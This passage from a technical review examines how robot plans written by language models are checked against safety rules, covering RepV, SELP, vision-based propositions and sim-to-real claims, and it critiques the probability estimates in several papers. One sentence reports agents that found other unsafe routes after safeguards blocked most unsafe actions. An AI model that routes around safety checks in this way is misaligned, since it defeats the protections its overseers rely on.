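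A higher pass rate saves time. If 30% of plans pass, a user needs more than three attempts on average to get one that does, compared with just over one if 90% pass. The robot can then run the plan that passed, with the same guarantee whether or not the model that wrote it was trained on verification results.

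## Rules in plain language and observations from cameras

A model checker can't write rules as formulas or determine whether a proposition such as "pedestrian ahead" is true. The method described so far therefore needs someone, usually an expert, to write every rule as a formula. To evaluate the propositions, a robot with a camera relies on a vision model, a program that recognizes objects in images and sometimes makes mistakes.

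Experts can also get formulas wrong. The RepV paper prints its pedestrian rule as:

G pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity

By the usual conventions, the G applies only to "pedestrian", so the formula restricts the robot only if a pedestrian is present at every step. The group presumably meant the rule from its 2024 paper, G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity). The missing parentheses may be only a printing error, but a model checker would test a different rule without them.

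### How RepV works

With RepV, users state their rules in plain language. A language model judges whether a plan obeys a rule, and a small neural network predicts whether that judgment is right. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, this took five steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, writes the plan as a robot program.
2. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, reads the plan and the rule, judges whether the plan obeys the rule, and gives its reasons.
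3. A text encoder turns the plan and the reasons into 1,536 numbers. The small network reduces these to ten, which serve as the coordinates of a point.
4. A linear classifier predicts from the point's position whether o1-mini's judgment is right.
5. RepV keeps the judgment if the classifier predicts that it is right and reverses it otherwise.

The group trained the network on rules available both in plain language and as formulas. NuSMV checked each plan against the corresponding formula, and the result showed whether o1-mini had judged correctly. The network learned to place correct and incorrect judgments on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

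The paper calls a plan "safe" when o1-mini's judgment agrees with the model checker, whatever the robot would do:

| o1-mini's judgment | Model checker's result | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| obeys the rule | obeys the rule | safe |
| obeys the rule | breaks the rule | unsafe |
| breaks the rule | breaks the rule | safe |
| breaks the rule | obeys the rule | unsafe |

A program that drives at pedestrians therefore counts as safe if o1-mini recognizes that it breaks the rule.

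The training set consisted of 400 plans, each paired at random with one of 15 rules. Another 400 such pairs were used for calibration, which is explained below. The 15 rules are five formulas, each worded three ways, and the test rules for driving are new wordings of the same five. For example, the training rules include "Always stop at a red light" and the test rules include "Red means stop; never ignore it". The driving tests therefore show that RepV can handle paraphrases.

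For each of four robots, the researchers had RepV check 40 plans against each of five rules. At least 95% of its verdicts were correct for cars in the Carla simulator and for the Jackal ground robot, which uses the same functions and tasks as the cars. Its accuracy was about 90% for a legged robot and a quadcopter. These two results are better evidence that RepV generalizes, because the rules were new, such as stepping aside for an obstacle or landing at less than one meter per second.

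RepV's accuracy was up to 15% higher than that of two baselines. The baselines were the language model GPT-4.1-nano, which judged plans directly, and a neural network trained on 400 samples. But RepV used o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. Without a score for o1-mini alone, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from reversing that model's mistakes.

The group also used RepV to select training examples for the planner. Fine-tuning on the selected plans, or on preferences based on RepV's estimates, raised compliance on 160 test cases by 10 to 20 percentage points over the baselines. One baseline was trained on all 400 generated pairs, and another on 150 pairs that o1-mini had judged with confidence. A comparison with fine-tuning on plans that had passed NuSMV, the group's 2024 method, would have been more useful.

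When a formula exists, there is little reason to use RepV. NuSMV took less than a tenth of a second per plan and gave a definite answer, while o1-mini took up to three seconds. RepV would be most valuable for rules that nobody can write in temporal logic. The experiments contain no such rules, because the group needed a formula to establish the correct answer.

### What the 0.971 estimate means

RepV also estimates how likely its verdict is to be correct. The paper's example is a plan for crossing an intersection under the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". According to o1-mini, the plan breaks the rule, although o1-mini's explanation mentions that the robot stops when it detects a pedestrian during the turn.

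The point for this judgment is closer to the center of the cluster of incorrect judgments (1.0975) than to the center of the cluster of correct ones (1.2517), so RepV reverses the judgment and gives a 97.1% chance that the plan obeys the rule. NuSMV confirms that it does.

The paper calls this number a "probabilistic guarantee" and derives it from Bayes' rule:

estimate = 1 − (1 − F(d)) × P(other cluster) / P(within d)

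Here d is the distance from the new point to the nearest center. P(other cluster) is the share of calibration points that belong to the other cluster, and F(d) is the share of that cluster's points that lie farther than d from this center. P(within d) is the share of all calibration points that lie within d of this center. In effect, the calculation gives the fraction of calibration points within d that belong to the center's own cluster.

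The derivation is correct, but the estimate is an average over everything closer to the center than the new point. Suppose that the calibration points look like this:

| Distance from the center | Own cluster | Other cluster | Share from own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.0 | 190 | 2 | 99% |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| all | 194 | 6 | 97% |

A new point at distance 1.1 gets an estimate of 97%, although only half the calibration points at about that distance belong to the cluster. Whenever accuracy falls with distance, the estimate is too high everywhere except at the center. The estimate for the point in the paper's example may also be too high, since that point is only 12% closer to one center than to the other and the formula ignores the distance to the farther center.

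The estimate also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set, which came entirely from driving. Yang and colleagues report estimates above 90% for one of the legged robot's plans and above 95% for one of the quadcopter's. They argue that the points for these robots have approximately the same distribution as those for driving, because o1-mini reasons in the same way about all of them. But RepV was less accurate on these robots, which suggests that the distributions differ in a way that matters for the estimates.

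The estimate also doesn't account for the size of the calibration set. If 100 calibration points lie within distance d and three belong to the other cluster, the estimate is 97%, but another sample could easily have contained one such point or six. *CPNav* (2026), a paper on robots that search for objects, describes a stricter approach called conformal prediction. It uses examples with known answers to limit how often a model's predictions miss the correct answer, and can include a correction for a small sample.

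### Letting a language model write the formulas

Another way to reduce the need for experts is to have a language model translate plain language into logic. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at JPMorgan had a model translate both a plan and its goal, then used NuSMV to check the plan against the goal.

With GPT-5 as the translator, the verdict was correct in 95.9% of cases. This excludes the 6.9% of cases in which the translation could not be parsed, and counting those as failures lowers the figure to about 89%. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.6% of the time and took a third as long. Some translations also passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. On this benchmark, the formal check made the verdicts less accurate because the translation introduced more errors than the check removed. The older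 GPT-4o reached only 52% with translation, so newer models may by now be as accurate with translation as without it.

Topcu's group avoids part of this problem by translating robot programs with Exe2FSA, a fixed algorithm. Its rules still come from people.

*SELP*, which Wu, Xiong and colleagues published at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025, reduces translation errors by voting. A language model rewords the user's command 20 times, and a second model writes ten formulas for each version. A program then groups logically equivalent formulas and chooses the largest group. For drone navigation, voting raised the accuracy of the translations from 88.4% to 98.0%.

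SELP then enforces the formula while the language model writes the plan. Each time the model proposes an action, SELP uses an automaton built from the formula to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, SELP sets the probability of that action to zero and the model chooses another. With this mechanism, 95.2% of the drone plans were safe, compared with 80.8% without it, and all of them completed the task. For a robot arm sorting blocks, the share of safe plans rose from 69.6% to 93.6%.

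These plans are fixed sequences, such as an order in which to visit rooms. The rules constrain the robot's own actions, and SELP doesn't use camera images. Topcu's group works on a harder problem, in which the robot has to react correctly to whatever happens around it.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies specification as the bottleneck for the whole field. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In another study the review cites, safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions by agents that use software tools. But the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they finished fewer than 5% of tasks without a mistake or a violation. The reviewers consider the evidence for most of the field's main claims very weak because each claim rests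 on one or two studies.

### From camera images to propositions

A correct formula helps only if the robot observes its surroundings correctly. In *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Yang, Neary and Topcu (2023) connected controllers to a camera through Grounded-SAM, a vision model that detects objects described in words and returns a confidence score. The corresponding proposition is true if the score is above 0.45, false if it is below 0.2, and "uncertain" if it is in between. When a proposition is uncertain, the controller stays in its current state and does nothing.

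In a road-crossing demonstration, Grounded-SAM misidentified a red light as green with a score of 0.4. The controller treated the observation as uncertain and waited. It might have crossed on red if it had used a simple yes-or-no reading.

The researchers measured the accuracy of these thresholds on Argoverse, a public collection of driving scenes. Of the propositions scored above 0.45, 98.3% were indeed true, and of those scored below 0.2, 97.5% were indeed false. The model checker proves that the controller obeys the rule as long as every observation not marked uncertain is correct. If a run includes N such observations, the paper puts the probability of obeying the rule at no less than:

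0.975ᴺ

The road crossing used five observations, which gives 88.1%. A robot arm that had to remove red blocks and leave yellow ones used three, which gives 92.7%.

The bound weakens quickly on longer tasks. It falls below one half after 28 observations, which take about three seconds for a robot that makes ten a second. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the errors are independent, but the same glare can spoil many consecutive images of a traffic light. Without this assumption, the bound for N observations is 1 − 0.025N, which is 87.5% for five observations and zero for 40. The true probability of obeying the rule may be much higher, because many errors are harmless, such as when a pedestrian mistakes green for red and waits longer.

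For the robot arm, the authors used the same thresholds and 97.5% figure. Their theorem requires the validation images to resemble those from the task, but the validation images were street scenes, which don't resemble colored blocks on a table. The 92.7% figure therefore has no real support, although the method would work with a suitable set of images.

### Separating perception from planning

A robot can break a rule because it missed a pedestrian or because its plan was wrong. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave each kind of error its own score. They used LLaVA, an open model that takes images and text, and calibrated both scores with images from Carla. The paper calls them uncertainty scores, but a high score means low uncertainty.

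To calculate the perception score, the group recorded the vision component's confidence in the correct label for about 3,000 calibration objects. For a new object, the method takes the second-highest confidence among the possible labels. The score is the share of calibration objects whose correct label received a higher confidence than that. If the vision component gives "car" 0.80 and "truck" 0.15, and the correct label received more than 0.15 for 94% of the calibration objects, the score is 0.94.

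Bhatt and colleagues present the score as a theoretical lower bound on the probability that the robot has identified the object correctly. Conformal prediction provides such a bound only for a cutoff fixed in advance, but here the cutoff depends on the new image. Suppose there are two labels, and half the images are clear and half are hard. On clear images, the model gives the correct label 0.99. On hard images, it gives one label 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the higher-scoring label is correct half the time. The cutoff for a hard image is then 0.4. The correct label exceeded 0.4 in all the clear images and half the hard ones, so a hard image gets a score of 0.75, although the robot has a 0.5 probability of being right about it. As in RepV, the easy cases inflate the estimate for the hard ones.

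When the perception score was below 0.7, the robot took another look by turning the camera, switching to another one or waiting briefly.

For the decision score, the model had to say whether its own plan obeyed the rules, and its confidence in "yes" was calibrated against NuSMV's results on 400 images. As printed, the formula includes only calibration plans that satisfied at least one rule. If the model had a confidence of 0.9 in every plan, every plan would get a perfect score, even if most of them broke a rule. In the experiments, however, the average scores were close to the measured probability of satisfying the rules in 50 real driving scenes:

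| Version | Perception score | Decision score | Probability of satisfying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one look | 0.842 | 0.279 | not reported |
| Original model, repeated looks | 0.936 | 0.306 | 0.316 |
| Fine-tuned on verified plans, repeated looks | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| Fine-tuned on verified plans for clear images only, repeated looks | 0.936 | 0.955 | 0.959 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on verified plans. Leaving out unclear images added 2.6 percentage points and cut the standard deviation from 0.048 to 0.025.

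A stricter threshold makes the robot more reliable but slower. In Carla, raising both thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the probability of satisfying the rules from 0.857 to 0.981. The average number of extra looks rose from 0.3 to 3.6.

Four of the fine-tuned model's 50 plans broke a rule. All four had decision scores below 0.7, so a robot that executed only plans above this threshold would have avoided every violation. The paper describes this as a reduction from 8% to 0%, but doesn't report how many of the 46 good plans the threshold also rejected. Even if it rejected none, zero violations in 46 plans is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

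The decision score is meant to save time during planning, because model checking slows down sharply as the number of propositions grows. Model checking took less than a tenth of a second in the RepV experiments, so a robot with a similarly short list of rules could run it on every plan.

In *VLN-Zero*, a later paper from the group (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a robot explores and maps a building under the user's constraints, then uses the map and camera images to plan its actions.

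Other researchers have continued to include the uncertainty in planning. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a book on a shelf. A radio stands behind its gripper, and the vision model wrongly detects that the robot is already holding the book. A planner that treats this detection as certain sends the robot to the shelf without the book. The paper's method, RoVLaP, makes plans that allow for such mistakes.

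### From simulation to the road

In their 2023 paper on fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues argue that a controller can keep "the same degree of formal guarantee" when it moves from a simulator to a real vehicle. Their argument has three steps:

1. The controller's decisions depend only on visual observations.
2. If the vision model is about equally accurate in simulation and in reality, the controller behaves consistently in both.
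3. A controller that satisfies the rules in simulation therefore also satisfies them in reality.

As evidence, they ran Grounded-SAM on images from Carla and on real driving photographs, and found similar accuracy at each level of confidence.

The second step doesn't follow, because equal accuracy can come with very different errors. Suppose the vision model is right in 95% of images in both settings, and the car moves off once the model detects no pedestrian in two consecutive images. In the simulator, the model misses a standing pedestrian in every twentieth image but never twice in a row, so the car stays put. On the road, low sun hides the pedestrian for one second out of every twenty, so the model misses the pedestrian in consecutive images and the car moves off.

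The simulator results also provide little evidence about the effect of such errors. In the Carla test, the controllers obeyed the rules using propositions from the simulator's own data, which a real car would not have. The argument also covers only the car's observations, but a real car can fail to carry out an action, for example by braking too late on a wet road.

A proof about a controller already applies to any setting that fits the world model, as long as the observations are correct and the actions succeed. Whether it applies to a real car therefore depends on how accurate the vision model is on the road, not in a simulator.

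In the 2024 paper on uncertainty, Bhatt and colleagues give a different argument for transfer. They compared the vision component's confidence scores on simulated and real images and found nearly the same distribution. From this they concluded that the two sets of images are "identically distributed". But they included only the scores of correct predictions. A model that is right 99% of the time in the simulator and 60% of the time on the road could produce the same match if its correct predictions had similar confidence scores in both settings.

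The results in the 50 real scenes are better evidence because Bhatt and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on simulated images. Its plans for the real scenes still had a 95.9% probability of satisfying the rules. The model checker evaluated only the plans, so this figure doesn't include mistakes a car might make while carrying them out.
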